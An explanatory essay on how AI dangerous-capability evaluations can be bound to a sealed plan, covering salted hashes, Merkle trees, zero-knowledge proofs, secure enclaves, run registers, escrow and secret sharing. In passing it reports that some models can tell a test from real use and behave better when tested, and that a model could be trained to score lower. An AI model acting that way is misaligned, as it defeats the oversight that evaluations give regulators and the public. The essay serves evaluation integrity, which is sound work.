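# Proving that an AI evaluation followed a sealed plan: zero-knowledge proofs, secure enclaves, escrow agents and auditors

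## What must be proved, to whom, and what stays secret

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. A careful evaluator writes down beforehand which tasks to give the model, how to score the answers and what score counts as dangerous, because anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that gives the outcome they want. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, asks evaluators to publicly register or commit to such a plan before the run.

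The evaluator can publish the protocol for most tests, but often not for tests of dangerous capabilities. Questions good enough to measure skill at building a weapon may teach some of that skill, and any published question can end up in the training data of the next model, which then scores well by memorization. So the evaluator uses a sealed plan, which is a protocol kept secret, in whole or in part, until an agreed time or event.

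Suppose a sealed plan contains 20 tasks and sets the danger threshold at 7 solved. The evaluator announces that the model solved 4. A regulator has to take on faith that the threshold was set at 7 before the run, that nobody dropped awkward tasks, that the tested model is the one the developer sells, that the scorer applied the written rules, and that there was only one run. The problem is to give the regulator good reason to believe all this without showing it the tasks or the model.

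### Who hides what from whom

The developer owns the model, and the evaluator designs the test. The relying party (a regulator, a customer or the public) decides whether to believe the result. There is often an intermediary too, such as an escrow agent who holds the plan or an auditor who reads it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what developers and evaluators have reason to protect. The developer's list starts with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By the paper's figure, they cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could misuse them. Architecture, training methods, training data and sampling procedures are trade secrets, and a description of the safeguards would help people get round them. A developer may also have a less respectable reason to hide the exact version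 of the model, because it may gain by submitting one version for testing and selling another.

The evaluator has a shorter list of secrets: the test questions, methods and metrics. Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show why methods need protection. Software in the cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and the emission controls worked properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

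Program code belongs on both lists, because the developer's inference code (the program that runs the weights) and the evaluator's scoring code can each contain secrets (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

| Item | Who wants it secret | From whom | What others still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Evaluator, relying party | That the tested model is the one named |
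| Inference code | Developer | Evaluator, relying party | That it neither copies out the prompts nor alters the answers |
| Prompts | Evaluator | Developer, public | That they are the ones in the plan and stay within agreed bounds |
| Scoring rules | Evaluator | Developer, public | That they predate the results |
| Transcripts (prompts with the model's answers) | Evaluator, sometimes the developer too | Developer, public | That the reported score follows from all of them |

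Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict in set notation. Call the developer M and the evaluator E. Let P(M) be the information that M wants to keep from E, and R(E) the information that E may demand from M in order to do its work; P(E) and R(M) are the same with the roles exchanged. If P(M) and R(E) overlap, there is a privacy problem. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps exist:

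P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅.

Evaluators often need information that developers keep secret. For example, evaluators would like to see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, because these give a steadier measurement than repeated sampling. But the same probabilities let an attacker work out some of the model's internal dimensions. Pressure for access is also growing. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, argues that outside testers need to look inside models because some can now tell a test from real use and may behave better when tested.

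The other overlap is odder, because the developer has no real use for the evaluator's prompts. It needs assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and protects what it learns, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the evaluator work. This seems to me the paper's most useful point, because the developer could in principle get assurance about the prompts without seeing them.

The definition covers only two actors, though. It does not include relying parties, who have no secrets of their own to trade and usually cannot see anyone else's.

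Current practice mostly protects the developer's weights at the expense of the evaluator's secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which the evaluator sends questions through an interface and reads the answers, as typical of most third-party evaluations. When the developer hosts that interface, its servers receive every prompt in plain text. The developer can promise not to keep the prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Developers give evaluators the weights even more rarely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*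 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same choice from inside Google DeepMind: either the evaluator gave up its prompts or the developer gave up its weights.

Bargaining power also matters. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that outside evaluations rested on voluntary agreements, so a developer who disliked the terms could walk away. Key companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). This access does not by itself keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer.

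Not everyone would agree that evaluators should keep secrets. Anthropic said it could have helped ARC (now METR) find more worrying behaviour in an early audit if it had known more about ARC's approach. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a test is good. Bucknall and colleagues respond that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that the level of secrecy should depend on how sensitive the subject is. A sealed plan also partly addresses these objections, because the evaluator can reveal the harmless parts immediately and more of the plan later.

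### The basic tools

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, usually written as 64 characters for the common function SHA-256, and nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same string. If the evaluator publishes the hash of its plan today and the plan itself next year, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed. But a plain hash can give away a text that is easy to guess. If the text is "The danger mark is 7 of 20", a developer can hash the sentence with each of the twenty possible marks and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random string, called a salt, before hashing and keeps it secret until the plan is published. The developer would then have to guess the salt as well as the mark. The salted hash is called a commitment because it binds the evaluator to the text without revealing it. *SlowLab* (2026),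 a benchmark for AI agents that plan experiments, committed to its random seeds this way. Without a salt, an outsider could have searched for the seeds by hashing one number after another.

A digital signature shows whose key signed a statement and that the statement hasn't been altered since, but it doesn't show whether the statement is true. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. If an auditor signs "The model solved 4 of 20 tasks", anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the 4 to a 3.

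A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. In the standard illustration, Ana is colour-blind and has two pens that look identical to her. Ben claims that they differ in colour. Ana puts the pens behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped. They repeat this twenty times. If the pens really differ, Ben can answer correctly every time and convince Ana, which makes the proof complete. If they are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right all twenty times is about one in a million, which makes the proof sound. The proof is zero-knowledge because Ben's correct answers only tell Ana whether she swapped the pens, which she already knew, so she never learns which pen is which colour.

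With AI models, the proof is usually a piece of data that one party computes and others check. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call the parties the prover and the verifier, and the hidden input (here the weights) the witness. The relevant type for sealed plans is verifiable testing, their term for a proof that a reported score came from the declared test data and the committed model under a specified protocol. But the prover has to run the model on the prompts, so a developer acting as prover sees them. Bucknall and colleagues found that the zero-knowledge audit schemes they reviewed protected only the developer's secrets and let the developer see the whole audit.

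A secure enclave is an area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read what happens inside. Trask and colleagues describe two worries that it addresses: a cloud provider could look at a customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one requested and return false results. The chip guards against false results by producing a signed hash of the software it is running, which outsiders check before they send any data. Trask and colleagues give the example of an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that takes two numbers, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the signed hash before sending their numbers. A double-blind evaluation follows the same outline, with weights and prompts in place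 of balances, so the developer never sees the prompts and the evaluator never sees the weights. It is harder than the puzzle because the millionaires can read the whole program, while the developer and evaluator may each want to hide part of their own code.

In escrow, a third party holds something and hands it over when an agreed condition occurs. For example, the evaluator might leave its plan with an agent who must give it to the regulator on 1 March, or on the day the model goes on sale if that comes sooner. If the evaluator encrypts the plan and leaves the key with somebody else, the agent can't read it. Escrow covers a weakness of commitments, since a published hash is useless if the evaluator later loses the plan or refuses to reveal it.

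### What a commitment alone proves

Checking a commitment is quick. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for fetching the tagged version of the preregistration file, recomputing its SHA-256 hash and comparing it with the published value. If the two match, the file is the one the hash was made from. The hash contains no date, so someone other than its author must have recorded when it appeared. A match also doesn't show what happened on the day of the test.

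*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a machine-learning study, shows that sealing a plan doesn't ensure that it is followed. The researchers deposited their protocol, code inventory and decision rules in advance, and Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, took independent snapshots. The plan called for an embargo on evaluating any model until all sixty had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers therefore saw outcomes before they made a late correction to a denominator and before they reached their verdict. They report that they did not change the scientific protocol in response to the outcomes. Every hash in the study could match and the embargo would still have failed. Readers know about the failure because the researchers disclosed it, and some of the records that might have helped an outsider check the rest are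 missing.

*SlowLab* went further and tied the lock to the run. The benchmark would not start unless the hashes of 167 files and six prompts matched, along with the identities of the models. This gives considerably stronger evidence that the run followed the plan, at least for a reader who believes that the program making these checks was the one used. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents themselves. The researchers recorded the hashes of those documents afterwards, from a version they had uploaded before the run.

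Commitments also don't stop someone from making several. An evaluator could commit to five plans and open only the one whose result it likes. A developer could have many versions of a model tested and report the best. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the top scorer. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI research agents that counters this by counting every audit started, including unfinished ones, against an error budget fixed beforehand, which works only if someone reliable keeps the count.

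A commitment with a trustworthy date proves to the regulator with the 4 out of 20 result that the mark was set at 7 before the run. It doesn't prove which model ran, on which tasks, or how many times, or that the scorer followed the rules. For those, the regulator needs evidence beyond the developer's or the evaluator's word.

### Persons, hardware or mathematics

A neutral intermediary can be a person or an institution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This takes no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and everyone has to believe that the intermediary is competent and unbiased. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has opened a modest working example, a sequestered testbed in which it runs models on data their developers have not seen. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology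 Evaluation Program*, data providers submit their datasets to the institute and model providers submit their models. Neither side has to show its secrets to the other, but both have to show them to NIST.

A secure enclave lets people trust hardware instead of whoever runs the computer. This trust is narrower, but it still assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude, as Trask and colleagues state, and that the chip maker will keep its keys safe. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, adds that enclaves typically offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. This is a problem when the machine is in the developer's own data centre.

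Trust can also rest on mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof assumes that certain computations are too hard for anyone to carry out. Peng and colleagues rate its verification power as strong and that of enclaves as "limited", but they rate its computational overhead as moderate to high and an enclave's as low. According to the workshop report, proving a model's computation has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover about the statement proved, but someone still has to write that statement. If the translation of the plan into arithmetic omits one of the 20 tasks, the proof will still be valid but cover only 19.

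## Writing a sealed plan that can be checked later

Anyone who checks a run needs something precise to compare it with, and most published claims about AI models don't provide that. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examined whether 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators could be validated using only what the creators had released with them. On a six-field rubric, 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete protocol descriptions and missing access to the evaluation context.

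That was a small proof of concept with a custom rubric, so the 21% figure doesn't represent the whole industry. Mahule found a similar gap in a larger audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, which used a different scale. Of 412 claims from model cards and public benchmark reports, Mahule rated 38.1% well supported. For safety claims, the share was 26.3%. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that developers routinely withhold the material needed to evaluate claims about frontier safety.

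An evaluator with a sealed plan also withholds material by design, but can fix ambiguous wording and gaps in the protocol before sealing the plan. It is too late to fix them afterwards because any change to the plan changes its hash.

### What the plan has to fix

An example evaluation has 300 secret items. The model gives one answer of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to each, or about 600,000 tokens in all. Each answer ends with a short result, which a scoring program compares with a key. A score of 40% or more, meaning at least 120 correct answers, is a cause for concern.

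| Part of the plan | What the evaluator writes down | What someone could do if it were left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, number format, safeguards on or off | Test a weaker or more heavily guarded version |
| Items | All 300 in order, or the pool and the rule for drawing them | Drop items that the model solves |
| Prompts | The full text, including system message and worked examples | Reword until the score suits |
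| Tools and elicitation | Permitted tools, attempts per item, token limit, any extra training | Make too little effort to show what the model can do |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings, random seed or its source | Try seeds until one suits |
| Grader and scoring code | Hashes of the program and key; for a model grader, its version and prompt | Switch to a stricter grader |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refusals, empty answers and cut-off answers | Change the denominator |
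| Threshold | Concern at 120 correct out of 300 | Move the mark |
| Runs and stopping | One complete run, and the conditions for stopping early | Stop at a convenient moment, or run again |
| Deviations | Faults that permit a restart, and who records them | Call an unwelcome run a technical failure |

A product name is not enough to identify a model. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* warns that hosted models can change behaviour while the test code and prompts stay the same. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) asks researchers to record an open-weight model's exact checkpoint hash and its quantization (how coarsely the developer has rounded the weights). For a hosted model, Vaccaro's template asks for the version and the date of access, which is weaker evidence because the provider controls what runs under that version.

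Safeguards also matter, because a model that refuses every dangerous question looks harmless until someone gets round the refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two of them cover the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation, meaning the work done to draw out the model's best performance. The plan has to state the elicitation in quantities, such as "no tools, one attempt, at most 4,000 tokens", because a checker can't compare a test with a phrase like "reasonable effort".

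Small choices can greatly change a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who chose the combination after seeing the results could have reported a strong effect in either direction. A capability score probably varies less, but even a small change could move a score near 40% across that mark.

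A small choice about exclusions can determine whether a score triggers the alarm. Suppose the model solves 115 of 300 items and refuses 20. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 115/300, or 38.3%, which does not trigger the alarm. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 115/280, or 41.1%, which does. Both rules are defensible, so the plan has to specify one. McCaslin and colleagues likewise want reports to disclose whether the evaluator set the score ranges before or after the run.

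A model picks each token partly by chance, and the random seed makes those picks repeatable. But an evaluator who writes a seed into the plan may have tried fifty others first. The evaluator can rule this out by using a seed that doesn't exist when the plan is sealed. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, sealed the plan for an experiment on two language models on 4 August, with a signed timestamp and three commitments through OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. The 16 random bits that assigned the treatments came from a specific later pulse of the NIST Randomness Beacon, which publishes signed random numbers at regular intervals. In the 300-item example, the evaluator could commit to a pool of 2,000 items and write in the plan that the beacon's value at noon on 1 March will select 300 of them and set the sampling seed.

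A plan also needs an account of the work that came before it. Otherwise, someone could try many set-ups and seal only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, though Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) discloses its earlier work well. It reports that the researchers discarded an engineering pilot of about 130 cases per configuration, and that separate exploratory probes had shaped their hypotheses, which made the later results a weaker test. The *Evaluation Cards* checklist includes a stricter item, a verifiable registration made before the evaluation is fully built.

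Things will still go wrong during the run. Panossian's plan allowed only one attempt at each run, but three runs had to restart after a local check of the timestamp files timed out, so the software marked that stage INVALID. All 320 samples were complete, and all 1,280 stored hashes matched. Panossian reported this and left the sealed text unaltered, including three statements that were no longer true. This was the right way to handle it, but outsiders still have to decide whether to accept the excuse, even if it is a good one. The plan could have settled the matter in advance by allowing a restart if the failure came before the program had read any item.

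The plan can also include planned changes, written as rules. One of Vaccaro's examples adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, and another switches to harder backup items if it exceeds 90%. If a researcher wants a change that no rule covers, the cleanest option is to write a second plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* added a paragraph to the prompt for two of its three frameworks and locked the new round separately, so readers can see both versions.

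### Committing to each part separately

If the evaluator commits to the whole plan with a single hash, a regulator who wants to confirm the 40% threshold must receive all 300 items, because the hash only matches the complete file. The evaluator can avoid this by committing to each part separately and joining the commitments in a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

Suppose the plan has four parts: threshold A, scoring code B, prompts C and items D. The evaluator adds a separate salt to each part and hashes it, which gives a, b, c and d. With H for the hash function, the next steps are:

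left = H(a, b)

right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

The evaluator publishes only the root. To open the threshold later, the evaluator gives the regulator A, its salt, b and "right". The regulator computes a from A and the salt, combines a with b to get "left", and combines "left" with "right". If the result matches the published root, the regulator has confirmed the threshold without learning anything useful about the code, prompts or items.

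Each part needs its own salt. If all four shared one, opening the threshold would reveal that salt, and the regulator could then test guesses about any other short part. The order of the parts also needs protection. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, includes each part's position number in its hash, so nobody can later pass off item 17 as item 18. The evaluator should also publish a list of what each position contains. Otherwise, the evaluator could put different thresholds at positions 1 and 9 and later open whichever was convenient.

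Each of the 300 items can have its own place in the tree. Nine rounds of pairing are enough for up to 512 items, so opening one item requires revealing the item, its salt and at most nine 32-byte hashes (288 bytes). McCaslin and colleagues ask that every report show at least one example item with an answer. Opening that item would let readers check that it came from the sealed set.

An evaluator who chooses the example may pick a flattering one, so the choice should be random and made after the commitment. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking model runs on other people's computers, has every participant publish a root, then hashes all the roots together to decide which positions to inspect. But the last participant to publish can see the other roots, try several versions of their own and keep one that leads to a selection harmless to them. Selecting positions with a beacon value released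 after the last commitment prevents this.

### Which steps an outsider can recheck

Some steps of an evaluation are fixed computations, which always give the same output for the same input. In the 300-item example, these include comparing each result with the key, counting the correct answers and applying the threshold. Anyone with the inputs can repeat these steps, and an enclave or a proof system can do them for people who lack the inputs.

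Running the model twice with the same weights, prompt and seed should give the same answer, but graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and how they group the work. A tiny difference can change one token and so alter the rest of the answer. The plan should name the number format and the hardware, or specify how much two runs can differ and still count as a match. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme for catching providers who swap one model for another. The scheme sets its tolerances by measuring how much runs of the same model differ across number formats and processor routines.

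Other steps are interactions that nobody can repeat exactly. An agent may browse a website that has changed by the following week, and a hosted model that grades answers may change without notice. For these steps, the evaluator has to log every message, tool result and grade in order, and commit to the log before anyone chooses which entries to inspect. In the *SAE-Feature Traces* scheme, for example, the provider first publishes a root that covers the prompt, the answer, the model's identity and a trace of its internal activity. The verifier then picks random positions for the provider to open.

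Random inspection is good at catching widespread cheating. If 15 of 300 records are false and a checker opens 60 at random, the chance of missing all 15 is about 3%. But if only one record is false, the checker will miss it four times out of five, and one false record can change the score from 120 correct answers to 119. When the score is close to the threshold, somebody has to inspect every record. Even a complete log only shows what the agent received, so if a web page was doctored before the agent received it, the log would contain the doctored version.

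A model grader can move out of this category if the evaluator uses an open-weight model and fixes its version, prompt and seed. A checker can then run it again, and grading becomes close to a fixed computation. The trade-off is that a stronger hosted grader may judge better. With either kind, a checker would want to know whether the evaluator compared the automated grader with human graders or other automated ones, as McCaslin and colleagues ask.

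Human judgement is the hardest to check. For expert grading, the plan can fix the graders' qualifications, their number, their instructions and whether they know who wrote an answer. A checker can then verify that signed grades followed those rules, but not that the experts judged the answers correctly. The plan also needs a rule for disagreements. In an illustrative report text by McCaslin and colleagues, three graders discuss any answer they disagree on, and 7% of the answers are dropped for lack of consensus. In a 300-item test, that would be 21 answers, enough to decide the outcome. Each grader should therefore commit to a grade before the discussion starts.

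Red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, leaves even less to specify in advance because the testers invent each prompt in response to the model's last answer. The plan can set the number of people, their hours, their targets and what counts as success, but the rest has to come from the log.

### Why the runs must be counted

Even a perfectly specified plan is worth little if someone can follow it ten times and report one result. Suppose the model's true rate is 42%, meaning that it would solve 42% of a very large supply of items like these. It is over the line and ought to cause concern. In a run on 300 fresh items, the expected number of correct answers is 300 × 0.42 = 126, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that number, is

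√(300 × 0.42 × 0.58) ≈ 8.5.

A single honest run misses the model if the model gets 119 or fewer. Under the normal approximation, with the cut-off at 119.5, that is (126 − 119.5)/8.5 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a miss is about 22.4%.

Now let the developer have ten runs, each on a fresh draw of items, and report the one it likes best, which here is the lowest. The chance that at least one falls below 40% is

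1 − (1 − 0.224)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92.

With ten runs, the model has a more than 90% chance of passing, and every number in the report is genuine. With three runs, the chance is 53%. If the plan had required the average of all ten runs, the extra runs would have helped the regulator, because the chance that 3,000 answers average below 40% is only about 1%.

Reusing the same 300 items reduces the effect without removing it. Suppose the model always solves 90 of them, always fails 138 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 72. Its expected score is again 126, but only those 72 results vary between runs. A single run falls below 120 about 6% of the time, and the lowest of ten runs does so nearly half the time.

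Something like this selection has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. They found another 16 on the leaderboard's vision section. They couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't establish how much Meta gained by choosing among the variants.

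To see how selection can affect rankings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that choosing among 50 tests adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, a gain that shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Its criticism of the researchers' simulation is fair, since the simulated gain depends on a spread that they chose, and their own text gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also says that the confidence intervals of the identical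 copies overlap, but this only weakly supports its case, because the copies differ only by luck and a developer who may publish the higher score keeps the good luck. New votes correct this on a leaderboard that keeps collecting them, but a sealed evaluation with one reported run has no such correction.

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that also submits models. The organisation behind the leaderboard, now called Arena, made a milder change. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. But if a model is already public,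 Arena will not stop a test once it begins, and it publishes the score.

A run register applies that stricter rule to sealed plans. Before each run starts, the evaluator enters it in a numbered list with the root of the plan, the model hash and the time. Afterwards, the evaluator adds a commitment to the result or the reason the run stopped. A certificate can then include the run's number and the total, such as 1 of 1 or 4 of 10, so the reader knows whether to ask about other runs. A public body could keep the register. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes host a secure preregistration track, with restricted access and an independent review of the method before data collection. An institute that already receives the plans could also number the runs.

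A register only contains the runs that someone enters. If a developer's servers received the prompts in the first run, the developer can rehearse on them privately without those attempts appearing in the register. The developer can also change the weights slightly between attempts, which gives each variant a new hash. A register that counts by hash would then show 27 variants with one run each, so the count has to cover everything the developer submits from the same model family.

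The beacon limits what a developer can gain from unregistered runs. If the developer commits to the model hash before a later beacon value selects the items and the seed, it cannot use earlier private runs to predict whether that selection will be favorable. Repeating the official run with the same beacon value gives the same items and very nearly the same answers. The developer can still use private runs to train a model to score lower. It can also seal several plans that each name a different beacon value, then open only one, so the register has to list every sealed plan as well as every run.

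## Leaving the sealed plan with an escrow agent

An escrow agent keeps a second copy of the sealed plan in case the evaluator loses the first or refuses to reveal it. Escrow is familiar in the software trade, where a program's maker leaves the source code with an agent. If the maker goes out of business, the agent gives the code to a customer who depends on the program. SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), a standard contract from a Californian agent, sets out the steps in detail. Most of these steps would also work for a sealed plan, but some of the contract's terms would defeat the plan's purpose.

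### From deposit to destruction

The evaluator starts by delivering the material to the agent. Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm, advises that a software deposit should contain everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the program independently. Similarly, a sealed plan's deposit should contain everything needed to score the test again: items, prompts, answer key, scoring code and settings. It must also include the salts, because nobody can match the parts to the published root without them.

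The agent should then recompute the root from the deposited parts and, if it matches the public commitment, sign a dated receipt. SourceFile accepted a sealed parcel and ran some routine tests on the code, and a customer could pay for a full verification. Beyond that, it took no responsibility for whether the parcel contained the source code at all.

To do this, the agent has to open the files. If the evaluator has encrypted them, the agent can confirm only that it holds a certain encrypted file, not that the file contains 300 questions. As a compromise, the evaluator can encrypt each item with a separate key. After the deposit, 30 items are drawn at random, the evaluator hands over their keys and salts, and the agent checks those items against the root without reading the other 270. If 30 of the 300 items are blank, the draw has only about a 4% chance of missing all of them.

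While it held the material, SourceFile could let its employees see only what their duties required. An agent who holds hazardous questions should also log every access and keep copies at two sites.

The conditions for release are harder to specify. SourceFile's included a written request from the depositor, the end of the depositor's business, and any event showing with reasonable certainty that the depositor could not or would not meet its obligations. After receiving written notice of such an event, the agent sent the depositor a copy and waited 30 days. If the depositor did not object, the customer got the source code. If the depositor objected, the agent kept the code until the two sides gave joint instructions, or until five business days after it received a ruling from a court or arbitrator.

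An evaluator could use the same right to stall a regulator for months. A sealed plan therefore needs some release conditions that the agent can check without asking anyone, such as a date. The agreement for the 300-item plan could use these:

| Event | What the agent checks | What the agent releases, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the result | That the published certificate contains the plan's root | Threshold, exclusion rules and run limit, to everyone |
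| Dispute about the result | That a party named in the agreement has asked in writing | The full plan, to the arbitrator |
| Regulator's request | That the request carries the signature of the named office | The full plan, to the regulator |
| Agreed date | The calendar | All parts that the agreement lists as harmless, to everyone |

At the end of the contract, SourceFile returned the material to the depositor, or destroyed it if it could not find the depositor within 90 days. Returning a sealed plan too early puts the evaluator back in sole control of it. An unpaid bill could cause this, because SourceFile could end the contract 30 days after giving notice of the debt. An evaluator who regretted the deposit could get the plan back by not paying, unless another party paid the debt. To prevent this, the evaluator should pay for the whole period at the start. If the plan contains questions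 that will stay dangerous, destroying it is better than returning it, although the agent can't prove that no copy survives.

### What the agreement must settle

Only customers with a valid licence and no unpaid fees could require SourceFile to release the material it held. A regulator or a member of the public has no licence from the evaluator, so copying that clause would give them no right to the plan's release. The agreement should name the offices that may request the plan, such as the regulator and the auditor. It could also name the developer, who may want to show that a bad result came from a faulty test, but if the developer makes the request, the escrow agent should send the plan only to the arbitrator.

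The agreement should also name that arbitrator and set a deadline for the decision. An ordinary court may be a poor choice, because the questions could end up in its public records. If the agent closes, the plan should go to a named successor without passing through the evaluator.

SourceFile's liability terms are a poor model for hazardous material. The depositor and the customer had to cover any claims against the agent arising from its work, including claims over ordinary carelessness, except in cases of fraud or of willful or reckless misconduct. Nobody could bring a claim more than a year after the event, but a leak may only come to light when a later model scores suspiciously well. A stricter agreement would make the agent liable for careless leaks and start the time limit when someone discovers the leak, though compensation can't make a published weapons question secret again.

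Software escrow is cheap. Level 1 Escrow's *Software Escrow Pricing* lists a flat fee of £895 a year. NCC Group charges £1,835 a licence a year on the British government's G-Cloud 14 marketplace, so three holders at that price would cost £5,505 a year. Escrow London's *Software Escrow Services and SaaS Escrow* lists prices from £1,395 to £24,995 a unit a year. An agent that had to employ security-cleared staff and store questions about pathogens would presumably charge more than any of these companies does for storing source code.

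### Splitting the key among three holders

A single agent can leak the plan, lose it or side with the evaluator. To reduce all three risks, the evaluator can encrypt the plan, store the encrypted file in several places and divide the key among several holders using Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. This method can be set up so that a single share reveals nothing about the key and the key can still be recovered if a share is lost. If the key were simply cut into three pieces, each holder would know a third of it, and losing any piece would make the plan unreadable.

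The two-of-three version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves its slope open. Suppose the key is the number 6. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The evaluator picks a random slope, here 5, and gets the line

f(x) = 6 + 5x (mod 17).

The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

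f(1) = 11

f(2) = 16

f(3) = 21 = 4 (mod 17)

If the third holder loses its share, the other two can still recover the key:

slope = (16 − 11) / (2 − 1) = 5

key = 11 − 5 × 1 = 6

The first holder knows only that the line passes through 11 at x = 1. A key of 0 would give a slope of 11, a key of 1 would give a slope of 10, and each of the 17 possible keys has a slope that fits. Because the evaluator chose the slope at random, the holder learns nothing about the key from this share. A real key usually has 256 bits, so the evaluator replaces 17 with a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶.

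A dishonest holder can spoil the recovery. If the second holder hands in 15 instead of 16, the slope comes out as 4 and the key as 7. The file won't open, and nobody can tell which of the two shares is false. Publishing a salted hash of each share at deposit makes it possible to identify the false one, provided each holder receives its salt and checks the hash. The evaluator could also hand out bad shares, so that the plan would never open. Verifiable secret sharing, an extension of the method, lets each holder check that its share fits with the others without revealing it.

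Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking what it holds. With one holder, the chance of losing the plan's secrecy is 5%. With the two-of-three split, at least two holders must leak, and the chance falls to

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The same calculation applies if each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share. Requiring all three shares would reduce the chance of a leak to about 0.01% but raise the chance of losing the key to 14%.

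These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Three agents who use the same cloud company could lose their shares on the same day, and a developer may be able to win over agents who all depend on it for work. Two holders who collude can open the plan at any time, so the developer should not hold a share. If it did, it would need only one accomplice to read the test. Giving the evaluator a share would serve little purpose, because it has already read the plan and may be the party refusing to release it. A public institute, a commercial agent and a university would be better holders.

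### Time-lock release

With a time lock, no holder has to decide when to release the plan. In a time-lock puzzle, the evaluator encrypts the plan under a key that others can compute only through a long chain of steps. Usually, the solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a large number n. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The evaluator knows the prime factors of n, which give a shortcut, and can set the puzzle in moments. To create a one-year delay on a machine that does a million squarings a second, the evaluator would require about 3 × 10¹³ squarings.

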